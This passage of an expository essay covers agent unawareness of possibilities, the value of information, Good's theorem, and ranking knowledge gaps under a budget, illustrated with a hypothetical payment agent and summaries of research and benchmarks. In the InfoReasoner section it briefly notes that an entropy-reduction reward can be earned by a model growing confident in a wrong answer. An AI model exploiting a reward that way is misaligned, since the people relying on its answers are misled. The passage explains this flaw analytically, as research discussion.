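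However, Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result that needs its assumptions to hold only in the actual state. Suppose that an agent aware of "*A* and *B*" is aware of *A* and of *B*, and that an agent aware of "not *A*" is aware of *A*. Adding "and" plus a truism to an event leaves its set of states unchanged, so an agent aware of any event is also aware of the truism, and hence of its opposite, a contradiction. Adding "and" plus any other event to a contradiction also leaves its set of states unchanged, so the agent is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman reject the assumption about "and" for some important kinds of awareness. That assumption is much harder to reject for concepts, since an agent that can conceive of a held charge leading to a complaint can surely conceive of a held charge. For gaps like this one, a single set of states still seems inadequate.

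Unawareness also differs from overconfidence, though some definitions merge them. Under plausibility, an agent that is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. Some economists count any agent that meets both conditions as unaware. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) points out that this essentially makes overconfidence impossible. The payment agent, for example, is fully aware of its yen rule, yet it meets both conditions. It doesn't know that the rule is correct, because the rule is wrong, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know this.

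### Models with room for unawareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) predates the theorem but offers one solution, a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the later version that Schipper describes, the model keeps a single set of states and attaches to each state a list of the statements the agent is aware of. Knowledge in the standard sense is called implicit knowledge, and explicit knowledge also requires awareness. The payment agent implicitly knows every truism about holds but explicitly knows none of them, so necessitation fails for explicit knowledge and the proof fails at step 4.

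Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret. It is as if Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The model also suits an outside observer better than the agent it describes, because an agent that read it would become aware of everything in it.

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) instead use several state spaces with different vocabularies. In one of their examples, which Schipper retells, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is considering a sale. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by $20 but unaware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer is aware only of the innovation. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Three smaller spaces are below it: one with two states for the lawsuit alone, one with two states for the innovation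 alone, and one with a single state that mentions neither.

The owner reasons in the lawsuit space whatever the true state is. Statements about the innovation are neither true nor false in that space, so it contains no truisms about the innovation that the owner would have to know. When the owner thinks about the buyer, the model places the buyer's reasoning in the single-state space, so the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. An outsider can therefore know exactly what an agent is unaware of, even though the agent cannot.

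Another model in Schipper's survey, by the economist Jing Li, gives the agent a list of yes-or-no questions. An agent with *n* questions can distinguish 2ⁿ states, so ten questions let it distinguish 1,024, and an eleventh would double that. A known unknown is a question on the list, and a gap the agent is unaware of is a question missing from it.

### When a new possibility appears

When an agent rules out a possibility, ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the relative likelihoods of the remaining possibilities the same. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) applies the same principle when an agent learns of a new possibility. Suppose the payment agent reads a notice about holds and estimates that banks will hold 10% of charges. It divides the other 90% in the old ratio of 97 to 3, which gives 87.3% for approval and 2.7% for decline. If the banks later abolished holds, ordinary updating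 would restore the original 97% and 3%.

Karni and Vierø derive their theory from assumptions about choices. One is that a person's ranking of gambles does not depend on which other actions they are considering, so the discovery does not change their attitude to risk. The rule does not supply the 10%, which has to come from the notice or from experience. News of a new possibility also often brings information about the old ones, and keeping the old ratio is reasonable only when it does not. For example, if banks now hold two thirds of the charges they used to decline, the correct figures are 97% approved, 1% declined and 2% held, and approvals become 97 times as common as declines instead of about 32 times.

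### Putting a value on surprise

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a particular event, but it can still know that it is unaware of something. The payment agent once missed holds, so it has good reason to think that the banks may have made other changes it can't name. Karni and Vierø (2016) include this attitude in a theory of choice, where a decision maker has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences and assigns a utility to consequences that it cannot imagine and that may not exist.

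Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give a similar rule for an agent that acts on beliefs about causes. The agent considers several causal models, which are sets of equations for how some things depend on others, and assigns each a probability. The ordinary value *V* of an action is its expected payoff now plus the discounted value of acting later on what the agent will have learned. To this the rule adds two guesses. One is the chance *ξ* that the action will produce an observation that the agent's present beliefs cannot explain. The other is the value *v* of discovering something unforeseeable. The total is

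*ξ* · *v* + (1 − *ξ*) · *V*.

Suppose an action has an ordinary value of 20 and a 0.1 chance of surprise, and the agent values surprise at 50. The action's total value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 5 + 18 = 23. The agent would prefer it to an action worth 22 with no chance of surprise.

Allowing for surprise changes the action's value by *ξ*(*v* − *V*), which is 3 here. If the action's ordinary value were 60, the same allowance would reduce it to 59. Halpern and colleagues point out that novelty appeals to such an agent only when the options it understands are poor. If the agent expected surprises to be harmful and valued them at −50, the original action would be worth 13.

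Halpern and colleagues take both guesses as given, so anyone using the rule has to justify them. The agent could estimate the chance of surprise by counting in its log how often similar actions produced results it could not explain. Like the missing-mass estimate, this assumes that future cases resemble past ones. It also requires the agent to recognise surprises and to have tried such actions often enough. Without such a count, the agent's guess may be too optimistic. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, agents expected only 27% of the drop in their scores on hidden cases designed to differ from the ones provided.

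The value of surprise is much harder to justify. An average over past surprises could leave out a rare disaster that outweighs all the others. The rule also uses the same *v* for every action, although an unexpected result in the processor's test system costs far less than one involving customers' money. In the example, the agent prefers the surprising action to the safe one worth 22 whenever it values surprise above 40, and a handful of past surprises could hardly show whether the right figure is 30 or 50. A separate value for each kind of action, set by someone who would bear the cost, would be easier to defend. (Where the harm could be severe, the agent might defer to a mentor instead.)

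### Beliefs that never meet contrary evidence

Exploration matters because an agent can keep acting on a false belief without seeing evidence against it. Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as one in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces observations that leave those beliefs unchanged. The agent therefore repeats the action indefinitely. The researchers give the example of a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every morning, as the tribe expects, so the tribe could discover its mistake only by skipping the ritual.

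A contrasting example is a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snakes to disappear, but people breed them for the money and many escape. In the paper's units, he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His beliefs cannot explain this result, so he revises them and withdraws the bounty. The governor was as sure of his false beliefs as the tribe was of theirs, but the action he preferred happened to test whether his beliefs were true.

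The payment agent could easily end up in the tribe's position. If it believes that the processor blocks any merchant who sends more than one request a second, it will space out its requests and never risk a block, so every day without one will fit its belief. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* adds that early or decisive action can change the environment in ways that remove the evidence of a mistake, so apparent success makes the agent more confident.

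If chance plays no part in the outcomes, an agent whose set of possible models includes the true one always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one model and the number of models is finite. If chance does play a part, an agent may never settle. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two actions, left and right, each of which pays off half the time. The agent is sure that one pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which. When it keeps choosing right, it wins half the time and concludes that left must be better. It switches to left, again wins half the time, and eventually switches back. It keeps switching forever because it never considers that both might pay off equally often.

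An agent can suspect that it has missed something and still keep a false belief. Suppose the tribe values a morning with the ritual at 9 and a morning without the sun at 0, and counts each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's. Performing the ritual every day is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and skipping it once is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the tribe thinks skipping has a 10% chance of leading to a surprise worth *v*, the value of skipping becomes 0.1*v* + 0.9 × 81. This exceeds 90 only when *v* is above 171, nearly twice the value of performing the ritual every day.

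### Learning agents that meet the unforeseen

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can add new concepts to its model of a task. In one example, a farming agent chooses seed and fertiliser for barley and knows about soil, rain and yield. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of the fungus and didn't know it could apply fungicide, so it has to add both to its model and work out how they affect everything else. Innes and colleagues doubt that it would have discovered either by planting more barley.

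Such an agent can sometimes detect that a concept is missing before anyone supplies it. In this framework, the reward depends only on the values of the variables in the model. If two harvests look identical to the agent but bring different rewards, a variable must be missing from the model or from its definition of the reward. When the agent revises its model, it must account for everything it has observed to be possible, however rare. Otherwise, it keeps the model as simple as the evidence allows and changes as little as it can. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it began without critical variables.

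This result depends on an expert who knows the true problem completely and gives only sincere, competent and relevant advice. Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent's initial list of variables is incomplete but contains nothing wrong, and that the agent cannot recover past values of a variable it has only just learned about. The last assumption is realistic for the payment agent, because its old log may not show which charges the banks held. It would then have to start collecting that information.

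Without an expert, an agent needs a starting value for anything new it meets. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, consider an agent that learns by trial and error and reaches a state it did not know existed. It gives the new state the average value of the states it already knows, and tries whichever action has the highest average value across them. If the known states are worth 10, 20 and 30, for example, the new one starts at 20, and the agent then corrects this estimate through experience.

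Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof requires that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state, which they call the homeland condition. The learning method could ignore a good state if its starting values were too low, and under this condition the average known value is high enough to use as a starting value. The condition would also make it hard to justify a surprise value of 50 when familiar options are worth 20. It may suit their example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for an agent whose known options are all bad.

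Zhu and colleagues describe their guarantee as comparable with those of leading methods that know every state from the start. Both upper limits on loss grow at the same rate with the number of episodes *T*. But with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, discovering states along the way adds a term *H*²*S*√*T* to the usual √(*H*³*SAT*), and the added term is √(*HS*/*A*) times as large as the usual one. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, it is about 32 times as large. These limits omit constant factors, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

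The method also assumes that the agent can tell a new state from a familiar one. If the processor's software reported a held charge as "declined", the payment agent would treat it as a familiar state and might send the charge again, leaving the customer with two holds.

### Blind spots that an outsider can infer

Someone with a fuller view of the task may be able to work out what an agent cannot see. In 2018 work by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, an agent learned about its own blind spots from expert feedback. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an outside observer who has a record of each situation an actor faced, the action it took and whether that action was an error. The actor may be a program or a person. The observer tries to separate errors caused by something the actor cannot perceive from errors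 caused by carelessness or lack of practice.

The observer considers every combination of features that might be invisible to the actor. For each combination, it works out what the actor would believe about each situation and which action would be best given that belief. It then calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if the actor usually took the best action and sometimes acted at random. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability for each combination. The method can distinguish blind spots from carelessness because random errors occur everywhere, while a blind spot produces the same error whenever the hidden feature matters. If the payment agent overcharged on all 20 payments in yen and none of the 980 others, carelessness would be very unlikely to explain the pattern.

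Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent could not see colour, assumed that every object was green, and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 data points, the observer gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent perceived both distances to the object but not its colour. It greatly overestimated the randomness, at 40%. Including randomness in the model still helped. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the model allowed for almost no randomness, the observer mistook random errors for additional blind spots.

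In a second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where the researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable. The participants also forgot ingredients, but the method could separate the two problems. Labels on the jars would fix the confusion between salt and sugar, and practice or reminders would help with the forgetting.

The observer in these tests knew every relevant feature and the best action in every situation. People overseeing a real agent rarely know that much. An engineer who has never heard of holds could watch the payment agent mishandle them and conclude that its errors are random.

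### How often AI forecasters ask what they may be missing

Forecasters never have all the information they need, so their written reasoning should show whether they consider what they might have missed. *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026), a study for the forecasting company FutureSearch, measured this by comparing agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with FutureSearch's own forecaster on 1,367 questions. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each explanation.

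Three of the ten habits concern blind spots. A pre- or post-mortem lists ways the forecast could turn out wrong. Other perspectives are readings of the same evidence by someone with different starting beliefs. Wildcards are events outside any trend. The table gives the percentage of explanations in which each was among the three most prominent habits.

| Forecaster | Pre- or post-mortem | Other perspectives | Wildcards |
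|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's forecaster | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Schwarz adds up the columns and reports that FutureSearch's forecaster focused on these habits 61% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An explanation can have two of the habits in its top three, so the sums may count some explanations twice. The share for FutureSearch's forecaster could be as low as 38%, still more than double the highest possible share for any of the others.

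FutureSearch's forecaster also made the most accurate forecasts, but Schwarz does not claim that these habits are the reason. The forecaster's explanations have sections headed with the strongest arguments for and against. This format would raise its scores even if its reasoning were no different. The grader ranked the habits against one another, so a low figure may mean only that other habits were more prominent. The grader was also built on one of the models being compared.

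The measure mostly captures attention to risks that a forecaster can already describe. In one pre-mortem, for example, FutureSearch's forecaster gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding law and listed a months-long government shutdown, a known unknown, as a way the forecast could fail. Wildcards come closer to the unforeseen, and even the best forecaster seldom gave them much weight. A forecaster with no concept of a possibility could not have named it under any of the three headings.

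## Ranking gaps by the value of closing them

An agent that can state a gap as a question can also estimate what the answer would be worth. The payment agent needs these estimates because it usually has more questions than time to answer them. Decision theorists rank questions by the value of information, which is the expected gain in decision quality from learning something before acting. Ranking by uncertainty alone could prioritise questions whose answers would make no difference to what the agent does.

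### What one answer is worth

Suppose the supplier of the ledger's database releases a patch, and the payment agent can install it or hold it back. If the agent installs the patch, the company gains $100 if it is compatible with the ledger and loses $200 if it is not. If the agent holds it back, the company gains nothing. The agent gives the patch a 0.7 probability of being compatible, and a check would show whether it is.

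1. If the agent decides now, installing has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = $10. Holding is worth nothing, so the agent installs the patch.
2. If it decides after the check, it installs the patch when the patch is compatible and holds it back otherwise. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = $70.
3. The check is therefore worth 70 − 10 = $60. If it costs $15, the agent gains $45 on average by running it first.

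In general, let *V*(*a*, *x*) be the value of action *a* when the answer to the question is *x*. The value of learning *x* is

E[max *V*(*a*, *x*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *x*)],

where each maximum is over the available actions and E averages over what the agent believes about *x*. This is the same quantity as the loss from not knowing the state in Okcu and colleagues' analysis.

Ronald Howard set out the calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity for a fee. No real test can reveal more than the clairvoyant, so no test of the patch can be worth more than $60. If a cheaper test passes every compatible patch but catches only 80% of incompatible ones, an incompatible patch gets through 6% of the time. The expected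 value is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = $58, which is $48 more than deciding now.

Calculating the value of an imperfect test requires the probability of every result, and these probabilities are often guesses. In the lecture slides *Information Collection*, de Neufville therefore advises scepticism about detailed analyses and recommends calculating an upper bound, the value of perfect information. If that value is less than the cost of the test, the agent can drop the test without further analysis.

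The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. Suppose the agent also does not know which of two log formats the patch uses, gives each a probability of 50%, and can read both. It is as uncertain as it can be between two options, and more uncertain than it is about compatibility. But it would make the same decision either way, so learning the answer has no value. Howard made the same objection to using information theory outside communications. The theory measures information by probabilities alone, so if losing all one's money and eating an unusual supper are equally likely, they count as equally informative.

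His main example concerns a company bidding for a contract. The company's own costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A bid of *b* wins with probability 1 − *b*/2 and then earns *b* − 1/2 on average. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would raise this profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the costs, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below the rival when the contract is worth having and stay out when it is not.

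These calculations give equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar gained. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures for someone who dislikes risk: the expected increase in utility, and the buying price, which is the most the person should pay for the answer. It advises against using the expected increase in utility when risk attitude is important. The agent can also compare the buying price directly with the cost of a check.

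### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's decision. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey's record, if both are calculated correctly.

The proof needs only one inequality. Let P(*k*) be the probability that an observation has result *k*, and let *W*(*j*, *k*) be the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Then

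Σ P(*k*) · max *W*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max Σ P(*k*) · *W*(*j*, *k*),

where the sums are over results and the maxima are over acts. The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that knows the result can still choose the act it would have chosen anyway. The two sides are equal when a single act is best whatever the result, as with the log format.

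This argument depends on several assumptions.

- The observation costs nothing, including time.
- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- Making the observation does not change how well any of the acts will turn out.

The last assumption can easily fail in practice. If asking the processor about a charge makes it freeze the account, the payment agent may be better off not asking. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. Other assumptions of Good's can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a log entry the agent only partly trusts.

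The theorem also holds only on average, so a particular answer can still do harm. In a second paper on the bidding example, Howard calculated a 7/32 probability that knowing its own costs would leave the company worse off than bidding 5/4. For example, a company that learns its costs are low will bid less, and if the rivals all bid high, it wins the contract for less than it could have charged. In 19/32 of cases the knowledge makes no difference. It is worth having only because the gains in the remaining 6/32 slightly outweigh the losses.

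Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the logician Janina Hosiasson anticipated Good's argument in 1931, in two versions. In the first, she assumes that a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and concludes that a bettor with more evidence will in fact gain at least as much. Without that assumption, she concludes only that the bettor will expect to gain at least as much, judging by the bettor's own probabilities. An agent with badly calibrated beliefs has only this second guarantee.

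### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

Suppose the payment agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the patch being compatible, when the true figure is still 0.7. It calculates an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = $85 for installing the patch immediately and $95 for checking first, before the cost of the check. The agent skips the check because the estimated benefit of $10 is less than the $15 cost. At the true probability, installing immediately has an expected value of $10, and checking first has an expected value of 70 − 15 = $55 after the cost of the check. Skipping the check therefore loses its entire expected net benefit of $45.

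If the agent gives compatibility a probability of *p*, the check appears to be worth the smaller of 100*p* and 200(1 − *p*). It appears to be worth running when *p* is between 15% and 92.5%. A belief of 0.9 is 20 points too high but would do no harm here, because the agent would still run the check. With a belief of 0.95, which is 25 points too high, the agent would skip it. Current agents can easily be wrong by that much. Before starting work, all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study overestimated their success rates by at least 35 points.

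Excessive caution can also stop an agent from checking. If it believed the patch had only a 10% chance of being compatible, it would hold the patch back, value the check at $10 and again skip it. This would cost even more, since holding the patch back is worth nothing and checking first is worth $55.

The less a check costs, the more confident an agent has to be to skip it. The agent with a belief of 0.95 would run a $5 check, because it values the answer at $10. At a belief of 0.999, it would value the same answer at only 20 cents. The yen error is close to this extreme, because the payment agent is so sure of its rule about prices that comparing one yen charge with the amount owed seems almost worthless, though the comparison would expose the mistake. The formula can rank the doubts an agent has, but it assigns little or no value to checking for errors the agent doesn't suspect.

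### Many gaps and one budget

Suppose the agent has $30 to spend on answering questions and cannot use leftover money for anything else. It has four questions, each affecting a separate decision.

| Question | Value of the answer | Cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the processor discard repeated requests? | $50 | $10 | 5.0 |
| Is the patch compatible with the ledger? | $60 | $15 | 4.0 |
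| Which refunds need a manager's approval? | $55 | $15 | 3.7 |
| Does last year's ledger balance? | $90 | $30 | 3.0 |

Choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit is called the knapsack problem. If the agent starts with the most valuable answer, it spends its whole budget on the ledger question and gains $90. If it starts with the best value per dollar, it answers the questions about repeated requests and the patch, gains $110 and has $5 left over. The best choice is to answer the questions about the patch and refunds, which costs $30 and gains $115. Value per dollar is still a good rule when each question costs little compared with the budget. It falls short of the best choice by at most the value of the first question that does not fit.

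Adding up the values in this way assumes that no answer affects the value of another. Reading the processor's documentation and testing the processor may both reveal what happens to repeated requests, in which case the agent should not count the $50 twice. Other answers are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding example, learning the company's costs is worth 1/96 and learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96, because the company can then avoid every contract that would lose money.

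Some answers are valuable only in combination. Suppose the company could switch to a faster way of settling payments that works only if both its bank and the processor support it. Each independently has a 50% chance of supporting it. Switching gains $100 if both do and loses $200 otherwise.

1. Without further information, switching has an expected value of 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 200 = −$125, so the agent stays with the old method.
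2. If it learns only that the bank supports the new method, switching is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −$50. The agent makes the same decision as before, so this answer is worth nothing. The same is true of an answer about the processor alone.
3. If it learns both answers, it switches in the 25% of cases where both are yes, for an expected gain of $25.

An agent that values the questions about the bank and the processor separately would never ask either. If it considered them together, it could also save money by asking one before deciding whether to ask the other. If each question costs $10, asking both at once leaves an expected gain of $5. Asking about the bank first, and about the processor only if the bank says yes, reduces the expected cost from $20 to $15 and raises the expected gain to $10.

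### The cost of deliberating

Considering every combination of questions quickly becomes impractical, since 20 questions form more than a million possible sets, even ignoring their order. Reasoning about how to reason, or metareasoning, also uses the same limited resources as the work itself. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how much of those resources an agent should devote to it. For example, suppose an agent has an hour and would produce $1 of value a minute without planning, $2 a minute after ten minutes of planning, and $2.50 a minute after thirty. It would produce $60 in total with no planning, $100 with ten minutes and $75 with thirty.

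Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual decision, minus the expected loss from the delay. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then acts. This extends the value of information to answers that come from further computation instead of an outside source.

The payment agent could use this to decide whether to refine its estimate of 0.7 for the patch. Suppose it is confident that more thought would leave the estimate between 0.5 and 0.9. The agent should pay $15 for the check at any estimate in that range, so refining the estimate is worth nothing. If the estimate might rise above 0.925, more thought could save the $15 and might be worthwhile.

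However, estimating the value of a computation is also a computation, so the agent could ask whether that estimate is worth making too. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that perfect rationality is the wrong foundation for AI because no real system can meet its requirements. They instead propose bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that the available machine can run. By this standard, an agent need not calculate the value of every question. Its designers can do some of the reasoning in advance and give it a rule that takes little computation and works well on the cases it is likely to meet.

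### Risk scores and worst cases

One such rule multiplies how often a gap causes trouble, how much harm it does each time and how easy it is to repair. If a gap causes an error *f* times a year, each error costs *h* and the repair costs *c*, the score is

*f* · *h*/*c*.

This equals the value per dollar in the table above, counted over a year, if the repair would prevent all of the harm. It is much easier to calculate than the full value of information because it doesn't require listing possible answers and decisions. But it can mislead when the remedy is information rather than a repair, because an agent could spend its budget measuring a frequent and harmful failure that it cannot prevent.

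The rule works best with real quantities. Teams often replace them with scores from 1 to 5, which can hide large differences. Suppose a review finds the yen error and also a spelling mistake that appears on every receipt. The yen error is rare but severe, so it scores 1 for frequency and 5 for harm. The spelling mistake scores 5 and 1, so the two tie if they are equally easy to repair. But if each of the 200 yen customers owes 5,000 yen and pays 500,000, the total overcharge is 99 million yen a year. Even if each of the 200,000 spelling mistakes cost 10 yen in complaints, the total would be only 2 million yen.

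Frequency is hardest to estimate for parts of a domain the agent has not examined. The payment agent has no count of errors in its unread records. It could use the missing mass instead, which gives a frequency of 3.7% for payments of unfamiliar kinds, but it would still have to guess the harm. The result also depends on whose losses count, since a score that includes only the company's costs leaves out harm to other people.

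Worst-case ranking orders gaps by the most serious outcome each could lead to, without using frequencies. For example, one gap in the procedure for moving the ledger might create a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it, at a cost of $1 million, while another creates a 30% chance of a delay costing $1,000. The expected costs are $100 and $300, so ranking by expected cost puts the gap that risks a delay first, while worst-case ranking puts the gap that risks destroying the ledger first.

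The argument for ranking by worst case is strongest when the agent cannot estimate the small probability accurately. Here the order would reverse if the true chance of destroying the ledger were above 3 in 10,000. A run of 1,000 rehearsals would destroy nothing about 90% of the time if the true chance were 1 in 10,000, and about 74% of the time if it were 3 in 10,000. A run with no losses therefore provides almost no evidence about which gap should come first.

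However, almost any gap could lead to disaster through a sufficiently unlikely series of events, and worst-case ranking can't exclude these cases because it ignores probability. It also sets no limit on spending. A reasonable compromise is to first spend up to a fixed share of the budget on gaps that could plausibly cause irreversible damage, then rank the rest by expected value per dollar. Choosing that share means judging how much protection is worth paying for, which no formula in this section can determine.

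### How well language models plan under a budget

The *TRIAGE* test, in which models planned which problems to attempt with half the tokens they had previously used, is the closest available test of these skills. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta set the top of their scale with an "oracle", a planner with perfect foresight. Finding the oracle's plan is an easy knapsack problem because every problem was worth one point. The oracle takes the solvable problems in order of how many tokens they need, starting with the fewest, until the tokens run out.

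The efficiency ratio is

(plan − random)/(oracle − random),

where each term is a number of points and "random" is the average for random orders. If random orders score 6 points on average and the oracle scores 12, a plan that scores 7 has an efficiency of 0.17. A plan that scores 3 has an efficiency of −0.5.

Ten of the 20 models took the test both with and without extended reasoning, giving 30 configurations. The problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and expert knowledge in several fields. Making the token amounts binding, so that a problem scored nothing if it was allotted too few tokens, lowered the score in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and subject, and the overall average fell from 0.10 to −0.60.

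The negative figure exaggerates how much worse than chance the plans were, because plans could lose points for misjudging how many tokens a problem needed, while random orders were subject only to the advisory rule and could not. The misjudgements were still large. In one set of plans, the model gave 80% of the chosen problems fewer tokens than it had used on them before, typically about a quarter as many. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems, instead of estimating how many tokens each problem needed, would have raised average efficiency from −0.57 to −0.13.

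Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also tested whether the models did badly only because they chose problems they couldn't solve. They gave ten configurations only problems that each had already solved. Median efficiency with binding amounts was −1.69, so poor judgements of feasibility cannot be the whole explanation. The models ranked the problem that needed fewer resources first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order. This suggests that they had some idea of which problems needed more, though not enough to set useful limits.

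Since a model might work more briefly if it knew its limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 were told in another experiment to finish each problem within the amount they had planned. They did so only 37%, 6% and 16% of the time, so the planned amounts were evidently too small for most problems even with this instruction. Their accuracy on these problems nevertheless rose slightly, and GLM 5.1's nearly doubled, from 8.8% to 17.1%. The instruction may not have caused the improvement, because the new attempts also differed from the originals in other ways.

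Models also planned to spend tokens on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Across all configurations, these questions received 51% of the planned tokens. They made up about 62% of the questions on average, so the models did only a little better than an even split. In the ten models tested both with and without extended reasoning, extended reasoning raised the share of unanswerable questions left out of the plan from 26% to 47%, and every model got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

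Efficiency averaged 0.10 but varied considerably, and no configuration led in all four subjects. In a separate comparison of prompts, Kimi K2.5 without extended reasoning scored 0.53 with the standard prompt and 0.66 when the prompt described it as an autonomous planning agent. The models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were lighter versions, as was GPT-5 Mini, so larger models from the same companies might plan better.

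*TRIAGE* tests how models rank tasks to attempt, so it is evidence about ranking gaps only by analogy. Both kinds of ranking require an agent to judge which items it can handle and what resources each will take. But Al Nazi and Roy Dipta gave every problem the same value, to avoid revealing which were difficult, and the solution to one problem never helped with another. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can recognise that an answer would change no decision, or that two answers are useful only together. It does suggest that an overseer should check an agent's proposed limits for its own investigations against the resources used by similar past work before making those limits binding.

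### Rewarding useful searches

Training could improve an agent's choice of questions by rewarding each search according to how much it helped. Rewarding only the final answer gives little guidance about which searches were useful. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents InfoReasoner, a method that scores individual searches.

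1. The model answers a question several times without the text that a search has found, and several times with it.
2. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do in response to the same question.
3. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group gives an estimate of what the model believes with and without the text.
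4. The difference between these beliefs determines the reward.

One way to reward a search is by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The reductions from successive searches add up to the total, so each search gets credit for its own contribution. The serious flaw, as Hu and colleagues point out, is that a model can earn this reward by becoming confident in a wrong answer.

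For example, suppose the payment agent in the retry question gives 40% to the correct answer, that the processor discards duplicates only when they have the same reference number. It gives 30% each to "always" and "never". It then finds an outdated forum post and moves to 90% for "always" and 5% for each of the others. Entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.39, so the search earns a reward of 0.7, although the agent is now much more likely to bill a customer twice.

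Hu and colleagues instead reward an increase in the probability of the correct answer, using

log P(correct answer, with the text) − log P(correct answer, without it).

In the example, this is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, so the search is now penalised. The model also receives a reward for getting the final answer right. Calculating the new reward requires the correct answer, which trainers have for practice questions. An agent at work doesn't have that answer, so it can only rely on what it learned in training about which searches tend to help.

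The reward also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. A search that raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 80% receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.7, whether the question concerns double charges or the format of a log. This training could make an agent better at finding answers, but the agent would still need a separate estimate of how much each answer matters.

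## Choosing what to learn when no task is fixed

The value of information depends on a decision that it might change, and sometimes there is no such decision. Suppose the company gives the payment agent a week on the processor's test system and tells it only to get better at its job. The agent doesn't know which tasks will come next, so it can't calculate what a practice run is worth. It could instead rank its gaps by prediction error, information gain or learning progress, which it can estimate from its own experience.

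### Three signals

Prediction error is the difference between what the agent expected and what happened. Information gain is the reduction in its uncertainty about how the world works. Learning progress is the rate at which its competence at a task changes with practice.

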